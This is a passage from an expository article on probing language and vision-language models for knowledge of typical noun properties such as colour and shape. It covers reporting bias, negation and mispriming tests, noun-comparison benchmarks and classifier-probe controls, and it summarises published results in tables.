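Here $c_a$ is the concreteness of adjective $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, taken either from published human ratings or from a program that predicts them. The adjective with the lowest combined rank comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "blue" has a concreteness of 0.8 and ranks 30th with RoBERTa-large and 1st with CLIP. Its combined rank is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1, or 6.8. If "friendly" has a concreteness of 0.4 and ranks 12th with RoBERTa-large and 5th with CLIP, its combined rank is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 5, or 9.2, so "blue" ranks above "friendly".

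The table gives accuracy at 1 as a percentage. Memory Colors is the set of 109 nouns, each with one typical colour, on which BERT-large had scored no better than word counts.

| | McRae | CSLB | Memory Colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 24.6 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| CLIP | 28.5 | 29.2 | 84.4 |
| Both, random weights | 35.4 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Both, equal weights | 38.7 | 48.3 | 71.6 |
| Both, weighted by human concreteness ratings | 40.1 | 48.3 | 82.6 |
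| Both, weighted by predicted concreteness | 39.9 | 49.9 | 84.4 |

On the McRae nouns, the combination raises accuracy from 24.6% to about 40%, more than any text-only model achieved. Very little of this comes from the concreteness ratings. Simply averaging the two ranks already gives 38.7%, and the ratings add 1.4 points, or seven nouns. Even random weights bring a gain of almost 11 points. The ratings matter a lot for colours, but there the best they can do is to hand the decision to CLIP, which scores about as well alone. (In the paper's main results, predicted concreteness reaches 88.1% on colours, slightly ahead of CLIP.)

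The pictures apparently contribute something that a second text model doesn't, since combining RoBERTa-large with BERT or GPT-2 improved results only slightly.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly on 411 nouns with at least two listed adjectives. They counted only the most concrete adjective as correct, and then only the least concrete one. These are "yellow" and "annoying" for a dandelion, and "triangular" and "mysterious" for a pyramid. CLIP did better on the concrete adjectives, while RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 did better on the abstract ones. GPT-3 is also a text model, but it did better on the concrete ones. That fits the results on scale and suggests that the difference between text models and models trained with images holds mainly for smaller text models.

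### Does the model need to see the picture?

CLIP had an advantage in that test because it was given images of bananas, while the text models were given only the word. Its score could reflect an ability to identify colours in a photograph, without any stored knowledge about bananas.

Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, removed the pictures. They took only the text encoders from CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and FLAVA, and compared them with BERT and its relatives on words alone. These encoders saw images during training but none during the test. They have no output layer for filling gaps, so the researchers inserted each candidate word $c$ into the sentence and chose the one that changed the sentence's vector least:

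$$c^* = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(M(\text{sentence with gap}),\, M(\text{sentence with } c)\big)$$

$M$ is the encoder. The method, Stroop probing, is named after the psychological finding that people take longer to name the colour of blue letters when the letters spell "red". It assumes that an incongruous word disturbs the rest of the sentence more than a congruous one does.

| Test | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
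|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colour (52 words) | 49.0 | 47.1 | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| Typical shape (109 words) | 58.7 | 43.1 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| Missing verb in a children's book | 91.4 | 89.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 |

The image-trained encoders are far ahead on colour and shape. The 35-point gap on colour is much too large to be luck, even though the colour set is small. The different scoring methods don't explain it either, since Alper and colleagues scored BERT with fill-in-the-blank prompts, which worked better for it than Stroop probing.

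CLIP's low score in the third row may come largely from the method. Sentence-BERT, a text-only relative of BERT, scored just 23.7% on the verbs with Stroop probing, where chance is 10%. Alper and colleagues' conclusion from this row, that training with images helps only on visual tasks, therefore needs more caution. The row does show that a good model of what things look like can be nearly useless for completing ordinary sentences, at least when probed this way.

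Cui and colleagues later applied almost the same method to CoDa, comparing "There is a penguin" with "There is a black penguin". EVA-CLIP, a larger version of CLIP, had a correlation of 0.63 with people's colour rankings. The best text model they tested, a version of Qwen2 with ten times as many parameters, had 0.59. PaLM-540B's correlation of 0.66 is higher than both, but it was given five examples. Models trained with images did particularly well on objects with one typical colour, as reporting bias would predict. EVA-CLIP and Qwen2 were almost equal on shape, at 0.48 and 0.475, and the image-trained model had no advantage on material.

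Models can learn the typical colours of objects even from images alone. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and evened out their brightness. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the object's typical colour from an image encoder's vectors, and tested it on kinds of object it hadn't seen in training. With DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, accuracy rose steadily with model size, from 41.8% for the smallest version to 48.0% for the largest. Always guessing the most common colour would get 14%.

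To check that the greyscale conversion removed all colour information, Chen and colleagues also used photographs of objects recoloured in unusual ways. The classifier couldn't recover the false colour from the greyscale versions but could still predict the typical one. Since it had never seen a lemon in training, it must have relied partly on features that lemons share with other yellow things, such as the texture of fruit. The encoder may therefore represent a general resemblance to yellow things more than the yellowness of lemons in particular.

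Pictures don't remove reporting bias altogether, because captions have it too. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection used to train OpenCLIP, describe where one thing is relative to another. Few people count the objects or mention what is absent when they caption a photograph. On tests of counting, spatial relations, negation and time, open models averaged 54 points below people, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Captions written to detailed instructions did help.

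Kamath and colleagues argue that colour is easier because it is visible and combines predictably with different objects. Black looks much the same on shoes and on horses, so a model can recognise a yellow banana even if captions rarely call bananas yellow. The same reasoning suggests that pictures will help less with a property like "four-legged", which depends on counting.

### Properties of all strawberries and of some

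Yang and colleagues split the McRae noun-property pairs, which cover more than colour, into prototypical and non-prototypical properties. By mean reciprocal rank, the frequency baseline did better on non-prototypical properties, such as those that only some strawberries have, as reporting bias would predict. Recall shows the pattern across models more clearly. All figures are percentages.

| | Recall at 10, prototypical | Recall at 10, other | Accuracy at 10, prototypical | Accuracy at 10, other |
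|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 36.5 | 58.8 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT-large | 39.4 | 48.1 | 58.8 | 51.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.1 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3 | 49.7 | 39.4 | 64.5 | 40.7 |
| CLIP | 49.8 | 38.0 | 70.0 | 43.8 |
| RoBERTa-large and CLIP, predicted concreteness | 56.2 | 46.5 | 74.9 | 51.5 |

The baseline finds far fewer of the prototypical properties than of the others. The gap shrinks to nine points for BERT-large and three for RoBERTa-large, and reverses for CLIP, which uses images. These results are good evidence of reporting bias, and also evidence that the masked models partly overcome it. The gap also reverses for GPT-3, but its prompt asked for properties directly, so the model's size may not be the reason.

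Prototypical properties seem harder for BERT-large to find when measured by recall, but easier when measured by accuracy. Part of the contradiction arises because accuracy favours nouns with more reference answers. The 386 nouns with a prototypical property have 2.0 each on average, while the other 807 noun-property pairs average 1.6 per noun over all 509 nouns.

The rest probably comes from how Yang and colleagues averaged. Over the same nouns, accuracy at 10 cannot be lower than average recall at 10, because a noun adds to recall only if at least one of its answers is in the first ten. Yet for non-prototypical properties, the baseline's accuracy is 58.0% and its recall is 58.8%. The likely explanation is that accuracy covers all 509 nouns and counts as failures those whose listed properties are all prototypical, which have no answer to find. BERT-large succeeded on 261 of the 509. If as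 few as 66 nouns had no answer to find, its accuracy on the others would match its 58.8% for prototypical properties, and the contradiction would disappear. Recall is therefore the safer guide here, and by that measure BERT-large does worse on prototypical properties.

### Rival explanations

Besides reporting bias, BERT's tokenizer may contribute to its low scores by splitting some adjectives. BERT-large fails to find these adjectives, but they make up less than 7% of the McRae pairs, so leaving them out would raise BERT-large's recall at 10 only from 43.6% to about 47%. Splitting matters even less in the colour tests, where nearly all the candidates are short, common words.

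Incomplete norms have a larger effect, since the two linguists accepted many of BERT-large's answers that nobody had listed. Again, the colour tests limit how much these missing answers can explain. CoDa's workers rated every colour for every object, and Memory Colors has one agreed answer per noun, yet RoBERTa-large got fewer than half right on both.

Model size is the strongest rival explanation to reporting bias. Within the GPT-3 and PaLM families, larger models did better on colour, although both families learned from text by people who leave out the obvious. But CLIP's text encoder scored 84.3% on typical colours with only 63 million parameters, and BERT-large is several times that size. A small network can evidently hold this knowledge if its training makes the facts easy to learn. Size and reporting bias are therefore better seen as parts of one explanation. Text contains enough evidence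 about the colour of bananas, but the evidence is so sparse and indirect that a model must be large to use it well.

BERT and CLIP also learned from different text, and captions may name colours more often than books and encyclopaedias do. Alper and colleagues looked for this in LAION and concluded that the captions' wording can't be the main reason for the gain. A cleaner test would train two encoders of the same size on the same captions, one with the pictures and one without, and prompt both for the colour of a banana.

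## Testing whether a correct answer reflects knowledge of the noun

If BERT completes "most strawberries are [MASK]" with "red", it may have learned something about strawberries, or only that "red" tends to occur near "strawberries". Hiding the noun shows how much of the answer comes from the template, and rewording the prompt shows how stable the answer is, but a model that has learned only this association can pass both checks. A stricter check is to change the sentence so that a different answer becomes true, or to add irrelevant text that should not change the answer.

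### All, most or some

Apidianaki and Garí Soler moved the gap to the start of the sentence, as in "[MASK] balloons are colourful", and checked where BERT ranked "all", "most" and "some" for their 788 prototypical noun-property pairs and the 808 others. For a prototypical pair such as "healthy banana", "all" and "most" should rank above "some". For "red apple", "some" should rank above "all", because many apples are green or yellow.

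BERT-base ranked "all" above "some" in 56% of the prototypical sentences. In the others, it ranked "some" above "all" only 34% of the time, so it ranked "all" higher in the remaining 66%. The table restates the results as the percentage of sentences in which "all" ranked above "some".

| | Prototypical properties | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, when both words are in the top ten | 56.0 | 65.5 |
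| BERT-large, when both words are in the top ten | 55.2 | 66.6 |
| BERT-base, whole vocabulary | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| BERT-large, whole vocabulary | 55.1 | 65.0 |

Both versions of BERT have lower figures in the left column, where a model that had learned which properties are prototypical would have higher ones. The two groups contain different adjectives, which may explain the reversal. Still, these figures are no evidence that BERT fits the quantifier to the noun.

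Word frequency explains the order better. In Google Ngrams, "the" is the most frequent of the four words, followed by "all", "some" and "most". BERT-base ranked them in the same order, but BERT-large ranked "most" highly. "The" came first in 85.7% of BERT-base's prototypical sentences, with an average probability of 63%.

The prompt is part of the problem. "The balloons are colourful" is a good sentence about particular balloons, and nothing in the prompt rules it out. "Some" can also mean either "some and possibly all" or "some but not all", as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Under the first meaning, "some bananas are healthy" is true even if all of them are.

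These defects can't explain the whole result, though. Competition from "the" lowers the probability of every quantifier but doesn't determine which quantifier is most probable. The ambiguity of "some" matters only for the prototypical properties. "All apples are red" is false on any reading, and BERT preferred "all" most often in sentences like this.

A fairer version would keep the adjective and change the noun. For a noun $n$ and an adjective $a$, let

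$$D(n, a) = \log P(\text{all} \mid n, a) - \log P(\text{some} \mid n, a)$$

$D$ should be higher for "[MASK] strawberries are red" than for "[MASK] apples are red". The probability of "the" has no effect on $D$, and a general preference for "all" raises both values, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared.

Some later models do vary the quantifier with the content. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) tested which quantifier three Mistral models accept in general statements that lack one. "All" and "most" each fitted about 40% of the statements, and "some" fitted about 18%, including one about berries being toxic to humans. The large share for "all" suggests these models also overgeneralize by ignoring exceptions.

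### Adding "not"

A model that has learned that robins are birds should give "bird" a low probability after "a robin is not a". In Ettinger's category test, BERT gave the correct category a higher probability than an incorrect one for all 18 nouns, such as "bird" over "tree" for a robin. When Ettinger added "not", BERT still gave the same category the higher probability for every noun, although it made the sentence false.

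Results were better on a few sentences chosen to sound natural. After "most smokers find that quitting isn't very" and similar openings, BERT-large always preferred the true ending. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that a robin isn't a tree, and Ettinger thinks the natural statements are probably more frequent in the training text. In the 1983 experiment that supplied the 18 nouns, readers' N400 responses also didn't adjust to "not", although these responses reflect only the first moments of reading.

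*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) added negations to the LAMA prompts. BERT-large completed both "birds can [MASK]" and "birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", at probabilities of about 61% and 74%. Over 2,996 ConceptNet items, its rankings of possible answers with and without the negation had an average correlation of 0.89. Replacing the subject usually changed the ranking more than negating the sentence did.

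The correlation probably understates how well BERT handles negation, because it covers thousands of words that fit neither sentence. BERT-large kept the same first answer after negation for only 31% of the ConceptNet items. But a new answer can also be false, so neither figure measures how often BERT handled the negation correctly.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. The network can therefore learn what "not" does, but it didn't learn this from predicting hidden words.

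Later tests of BERT gave conflicting results. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded Ettinger's 18 sentence pairs to about 750 and found that BERT was highly sensitive to negation. They suggest that the small test skewed earlier conclusions. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) adds controls that replace "not" with an adverb that doesn't negate anything. BERT-large passed the basic test but failed the controls, so some of its apparent sensitivity to "not" may be a reaction to any added word.

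Part of the disagreement comes from treating two abilities as one. A model can respond to "not" in the right direction without responding strongly enough to change its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured both with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", comparing a right answer ("mammal") with a wrong one ("frog"). They counted a model as sensitive to the negation if

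$$\log \frac{P(\text{mammal} \mid \text{with not})}{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{with not})} > \log \frac{P(\text{mammal} \mid \text{without not})}{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{without not})}$$

Six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, met this condition for 95–98% of the prompts. But they preferred the right answer in 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the prompts without negation. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They report the best layer for each model, which inflates the figures slightly. Apparently the later layers promote words associated with "amphibian" and override the earlier processing of "not". Ettinger's score of 0% doesn't rule out a similar shift in BERT that was too small to change its preferred answer, so the results of a negation test should include the shift as well as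 the preferred answer.

Larger models still have this problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often they repeated an answer that had been right without the "not". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Among three sizes of Gemma 3, the rate fell from 61% for the smallest to 37% for the largest. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that in earlier work larger models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse, except among models trained to follow instructions.

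The questions are strange, and a person might think the "not" was a mistake. But Yoon and colleagues found that training one Gemma model to react more strongly to negation raised the share of answers it changed from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other kinds.

Their most useful result for the study of nouns is that the open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A model that has learned very well that strawberries are red may therefore be especially likely to complete "strawberries are not" with "red". Failing the negation test is weak evidence against knowledge of the noun, because it mainly shows that the link between "strawberries" and "red" is stronger than the effect of "not".

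### Putting a misleading word first

Kassner and Schütze also tested mispriming, in which they put a misleading word before the prompt. The added word in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" shouldn't confuse anyone who knows about birds, but BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of 82% and "fly" only 8%.

They used only prompts that BERT-large had completed correctly, and the table gives the percentage that it then got wrong. A "strong wrong answer" is a word that BERT-large had ranked highly for the original prompt, though well below the correct word. In the last column, 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", separate the wrong answer from the prompt.

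| Source | Facts | Random word | Strong wrong answer | Strong wrong answer, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT often copes with random words, which holds for the encyclopaedic facts. But a random word spoiled half of the ConceptNet answers, and ConceptNet's commonsense statements are the closest of the three to noun properties. The sample is small, and the odd format may have caused some of the errors. Even so, BERT-large's correct answers about ordinary things seem much more fragile than its answers about capitals.

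An experiment on single related words suggests why. People recognise "pilot" faster after "airplane" than after "table", an effect called semantic priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, put such words before a sentence with a gap and measured

$$F = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{airplane. I want to become a [MASK].})}{P(\text{pilot} \mid \text{table. I want to become a [MASK].})}$$

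A value of 1 means that "airplane" makes "pilot" twice as probable as "table" does. The study tested 2,112 combinations of a target word with one related and one unrelated word. It grouped the sentences by the probability BERT gave its top answer when no word came before the sentence.

Priming weakened as the sentence became more informative about the missing word. In very informative sentences, a related word often made the missing word less likely. For "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 78% when the unrelated word "meteorite" came before the sentence. When "pork" came before it instead, "bacon" was not among the top five answers, and "eggs" ranked first.

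Property prompts usually leave many answers open, and in such prompts a single word, including the noun itself, has a large effect. "Strawberries" alone may raise the probability of "red", just as "airplane" raises that of "pilot". A researcher can test this by putting the noun before the neutral sentence that Misra and colleagues used: "strawberries. The last word of this sentence is [MASK]". If "red" ranks as high there as after "most strawberries are", the correct answer shows only that the two words are associated.

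Mispriming needs more care with properties than with facts. The prompt "Sweet? Strawberries are [MASK]" may well produce "sweet", which is true, so the misleading word has to be an adjective that people have judged false of the noun, such as "blue".

Newer models have the same tendency. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models raise the probability of any word that appears earlier in the prompt, even a random one. Putting "Bananas are yellow" before "Greece is located in" makes "yellow" more probable. False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. According to *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), the same research also traced the effect to particular attention heads and weakened it by disabling them.

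A higher probability for "yellow" doesn't make it the first answer, so this result is milder than BERT's confusion about birds. The same tendency can also improve answers. Llama 3.1 completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when other text came before the prompt. The practical risk for property tests comes from worked examples, because any adjective in an example becomes more likely as an answer. GPT-3, for instance, copied the adjectives for a kiwi to other nouns.

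### Comparing two nouns

The sentence pairs in *COMPS* keep the property fixed and change the noun, so neither common words nor a choice of several correct answers can decide the result. A model passes an item if, for example,

$$\log P(\text{can fly} \mid \text{A robin}) > \log P(\text{can fly} \mid \text{A penguin})$$

The choice of wrong noun determines how hard an item is. For "has striped patterns", the test pairs "zebra" with four other animals: the horse, its closest relative in WordNet; the deer, which shares the most properties with it; the giraffe, whose name occurs in similar contexts; and the bat, chosen at random. The test has 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 properties.

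The 22 models, which included BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, chose the right noun in 68.4% of the pairs on average. Even the weakest model scored 71% when the wrong noun was random, but the best model, GPT-J, reached only 76% when the wrong noun was similar to the right one. Much of what the models had learned therefore distinguishes broad categories, such as animals and bottles, and is less reliable for similar things, such as a walrus and a shark.

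GPT-J scored the right noun above all four wrong nouns in 53% of cases. *COMPS* gives the chance level as 6.25%, which is one half to the fourth power. This is too low because all four comparisons use the same score for the right noun, so they aren't independent. A model that ranked the five nouns at random would put the right one first 20% of the time. GPT-J still did far better than chance, but by a smaller margin than the published figure suggests.

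Accuracy rose with model size in every family except BERT, but similar nouns remained difficult. *XCOMPS*, which tested newer models in 17 languages in 2025, also found that accuracy dropped markedly when the two nouns were close in meaning.

For adjectives, the most useful check is to compare a sentence such as "strawberries are red" with the same sentence about a similar noun for which people reject the adjective, such as "blueberries are red". This comparison doesn't rule out word association, because "red strawberries" is also a more frequent phrase than "red blueberries". Researchers should therefore run the frequency baseline on the same pairs of sentences. The most informative pairs are those where the counts favour the wrong noun.

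### Passing a property on to a new noun

A model that has learned that robins can fly should also infer that an unfamiliar creature can fly if it is described as a robin. *COMPS* tests this with invented words: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The model can't have memorised anything about wugs, but it could still succeed by linking "robin" with "fly". A harder version therefore introduces both a wug that is a robin and a dax that is a penguin. The model should then assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" than to "a dax can fly". Both conclusions follow the same text, so the model has to track which creature is the robin.

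The table shows how GPT-J scored one example, in which the property is "has hooves". Scores are log-probabilities, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Text before "has hooves" | Right creature | Wrong creature |
|---|---|---|
| A horse / A dog | −3.829 | −4.963 |
| A fep is a horse / a dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.153 | −3.392 |
| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.919 | −2.895 |
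| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.616 | −3.092 |

GPT-J assigns hooves about three times as much probability for a horse as for a dog, and this difference carries over to an invented word, "fep", when the text says that a fep is a horse. When the text also says that a wug is a dog, the probabilities for the fep and the wug are almost equal. When the dog is mentioned last, GPT-J assigns hooves a higher probability for the wug than for the fep.

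On average, the 22 models scored 67.1% on the original animal pairs and 68.9% with one invented word. With two invented words, they scored 59.2% when the distracting sentence came first and 47.2% when it came in between. Guessing would give 50%. Larger left-to-right models did worse when the distracting sentence came in between. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance there, even on items whose simple version it had got right, which means it systematically preferred the creature mentioned last. Masked models also lost accuracy, but the position of the distracting sentence made no consistent difference to them.

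Success with one invented word doesn't always show knowledge either. When a model wrongly preferred the penguin in the simple comparison, it still got the matching wug item right 41% of the time. These inheritance items should therefore count only when the model has passed the simple version.

The choice of invented words affects the results somewhat. "Wug" comes from a well-known study of children, where it names a birdlike creature, so it may have been in a model's training data. When random strings such as "kifosa" replaced "wug", the models made the same choice in 93% of the items with one invented word, but in only about 73% of those with two. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gives a similar warning about "cokol", a computer-generated nonsense word that happens to resemble the Czech word for "falcon".

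GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored about 91% on a sample of items without a distraction, far above the smaller models. With the distracting sentence in between, all of them did worse than chance, including versions trained on code and human feedback. These results are a poor guide to the models of 2026. *COMPS* also scored sentences without giving the models instructions or examples, and acknowledges that either might help. The study didn't test people, so it is unknown whether they would resist the distraction.

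A failure here is limited evidence about a model's knowledge of nouns, since GPT-J had the right preference about horses and dogs all along. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found that models were more likely to pass a new property from a category to something that both belonged to the category and closely resembled it. Models may therefore pass a property from birds to sparrows more readily than to penguins, even when it belongs to all birds.

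### Typical members and exceptions

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether language models reflect such differences, using Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". For each category, it compared the example that people thought of most readily with the one they thought of least readily. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher for pairs far apart than for close ones.

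*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared models' internal vectors with people's typicality ratings and found only modest correlations. At the input layer, the vectors of BERT-large and most other encoders matched the ratings better than those of the much larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, so size isn't the most important factor, at least on this measure.

Exceptions also affect how to interpret a property prompt. "Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement that people accept even though penguins don't fly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some generics are true of only part of the group, such as "ducks lay eggs", and some of very few members, such as "pit bulls attack children". The template "NOUNS are [MASK]" produces generics, so a model that completes it with "dangerous" may have learned a striking fact about a few instances. "Most NOUNS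 are [MASK]" is therefore the better prompt for prototypical properties.

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes a test for models that can answer questions. The tester asks the model whether "Birds fly" is true, then asks again after adding the statement "Penguins don't fly". Someone who understands generics, which allow exceptions, will still agree. As a control, the tester replaces the statement about penguins with "Owls fly" or an irrelevant statement about hoes. If the model's answer also changes after the statement about hoes, the exception didn't cause the change.

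### What each failure means

| Check | What failure looks like | What it means | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | "All" ranks above "some" for red apples | The model hasn't shown that it has learned how widely the property holds | Vary the quantifier, but may overuse "all" |
| Negation | "Fly" comes first after "birds cannot" | The association outweighs "not"; weak evidence about the noun | Still fail often in 2026 |
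| Misleading word | "Talk?" changes "fly" to "talk" | The correct answer depends on a fragile association | Still favour words from the prompt, though the answer may not change |
| Two nouns | "Can fly" is more probable for a penguin than for a robin | The model may have learned the property only for the broader category | Better with size, but still weaker on similar nouns |
| New noun with distraction | The creature mentioned last gets the hooves | The model loses track of the text, even if it has learned about horses | GPT-3.5 failed; newer models need retesting |
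| Typicality | "Penguin" fits "bird" as well as "robin" does | The model has the category without its typical members | Succeed mainly when the difference is large |

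## Checking the result with other methods and newer models

When BERT leaves a property out of its answers, a researcher can test for it by training a small classifier on the network's internal vectors or by training the network itself on examples. Newer models can also answer questions and write lists of properties. The results often disagree with the cloze probe, sometimes because the probe missed a property and sometimes because the other method introduced the property itself.

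### Training a classifier

Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested whether BERT-base's vectors separate prototypical adjective-noun pairs, such as "red strawberry", from others, such as "rotten strawberry". They reasoned that a prototypical adjective adds little to the noun, so inserting it should barely change the noun's vector. They took sentences from a web corpus, such as one containing "the size of a small tangerine", deleted the adjective, and computed the noun's vector in both versions. The best setup gave a logistic regression classifier two numbers for each pair, the cosine and the distance between the vector without the adjective and the sum of both vectors.

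The data had 783 prototypical adjective-noun pairs and 783 non-prototypical ones. When the norms had too few non-prototypical adjectives for a noun, the researchers added the adjectives that most often preceded it in the corpus, as in "organic celery". No adjective appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing that "small" is usually prototypical. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, which means training all its weights on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

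| Method | Adjective and noun in a sentence | Phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| Classifier on BERT's vectors | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| Classifier on fastText word vectors | – | 59.3 |
| Classifier on word2vec word vectors | – | 55.9 |
| Always answering "prototypical" | – | 50.7 |

BERT's vectors clearly contain relevant information, but 65.8% is a modest score when random guessing would score 50%. The two older sets of word vectors worked best when the classifier used only the adjective's vector, so fastText's 59.3% comes from recognizing adjectives that resemble prototypical ones in the training data. If so, the noun information in BERT's vectors adds at most six or seven points.

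Sentence context may add less than it seems to, because the format of some examples may give away the answer. For 588 of the 1,566 pairs, the researchers found no suitable sentence, so they compared a template, such as "raspberries are edible", with the bare word "raspberries". The adjectives they had added from the corpus were bound to occur there, so the pairs in template form probably included a larger share of prototypical ones. A classifier could then gain accuracy just by detecting the template. Using the phrase alone removes this clue and lowers accuracy, though the loss of context may also be responsible for the drop. Scoring the 978 pairs with real sentences separately would show whether the template or the context explains the difference. Testing a rule that labels a pair prototypical whenever its phrase is rare would also help, since the researchers chose the added adjectives for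 being common.

### Inserting an adjective into a sentence

The study's other test uses AddOne, a set of 5,560 sentence pairs that Pavlick and Callison-Burch published in 2016. The second sentence in each pair adds one adjective to the first, for example changing "culture" to "traditional culture". People judged whether the first sentence implies the second, as "lobster" implies "red lobster".

| Method | Accuracy | Share of implied sentences found |
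|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 64.0% |
| Most common answer for each adjective | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 91.2% | 68.4% |
| Earlier neural network | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| Always answering "not implied" | 85.3% | 0% |

Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT successfully uses the relation between adjective and noun. The comparison with the earlier network supports this, but the second row of the table casts doubt on it. The rule in that row gives each adjective its most common label in the training data, ignoring the noun, yet it scores one point higher than BERT. The test set has only about 390 pairs, so one point is about four pairs, and the two methods are effectively tied. In AddOne, unlike in the classification data, the same adjectives can appear in both training and test, so BERT may have learned the same rule. Test pairs in which one adjective has different labels with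 different nouns would show whether it did.

Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The version that scored 91.2% used the vectors of the noun and the adjective to label each sentence. Another version used the vector of BERT's start-of-text marker, which is the standard method for sentence pairs. It labelled every sentence as implied and scored 14.7%.

### Has the classifier learned the task itself?

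The standing objection to trained classifiers is that the labelled examples may teach them the answer. A large classifier needs only enough information in the vectors to tell words apart, and can then memorize a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same classifier on those labels. Every occurrence of "dog" might be marked as a verb, for instance. Since the labels are arbitrary, a classifier can only learn them by memorizing. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

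$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with classifiers that label each word's part of speech. A linear classifier got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real ones fell by only 0.1 points.

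Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to contain the information. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps in predicting both real and random labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that the classifier alone is responsible for learning random labels. The classifier can learn them only if the vectors identify the word, so the control measures both the classifier and the vectors. The paper's own method, which replaces the classifier with a prompt, learned 74.5% of the random labels. Selectivity would rank it as the worst method tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggest the opposite. As *Understanding AI from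 the Inside* (2026) explains, low selectivity means that nobody can tell whether the classifier relied on the information. It doesn't prove that the information is missing from the vectors.

The classifier in the strawberry test is fairly safe from this objection. It has two inputs, its test adjectives are new, and each noun has as many prototypical adjectives as other ones, so memorizing nouns doesn't help either. But it could still learn which kinds of adjective tend to be prototypical, as the fastText classifier did. A recent variant of the control would detect this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to rule out that a classifier was using only the position. For nouns, a researcher could shuffle the labels among pairs that share an adjective. If the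 classifier does as well on the shuffled labels, it isn't using the noun.

Even a selective classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, a criticism that *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists among the problems with probing. So when a classifier succeeds where the cloze probe fails, the property may be present in the vectors without affecting the word that BERT puts in the gap. The results also differ for a simpler reason, which is that deciding whether "red" is typical of strawberries is a different task from coming up with "red".

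### Asking a question instead of reading probabilities

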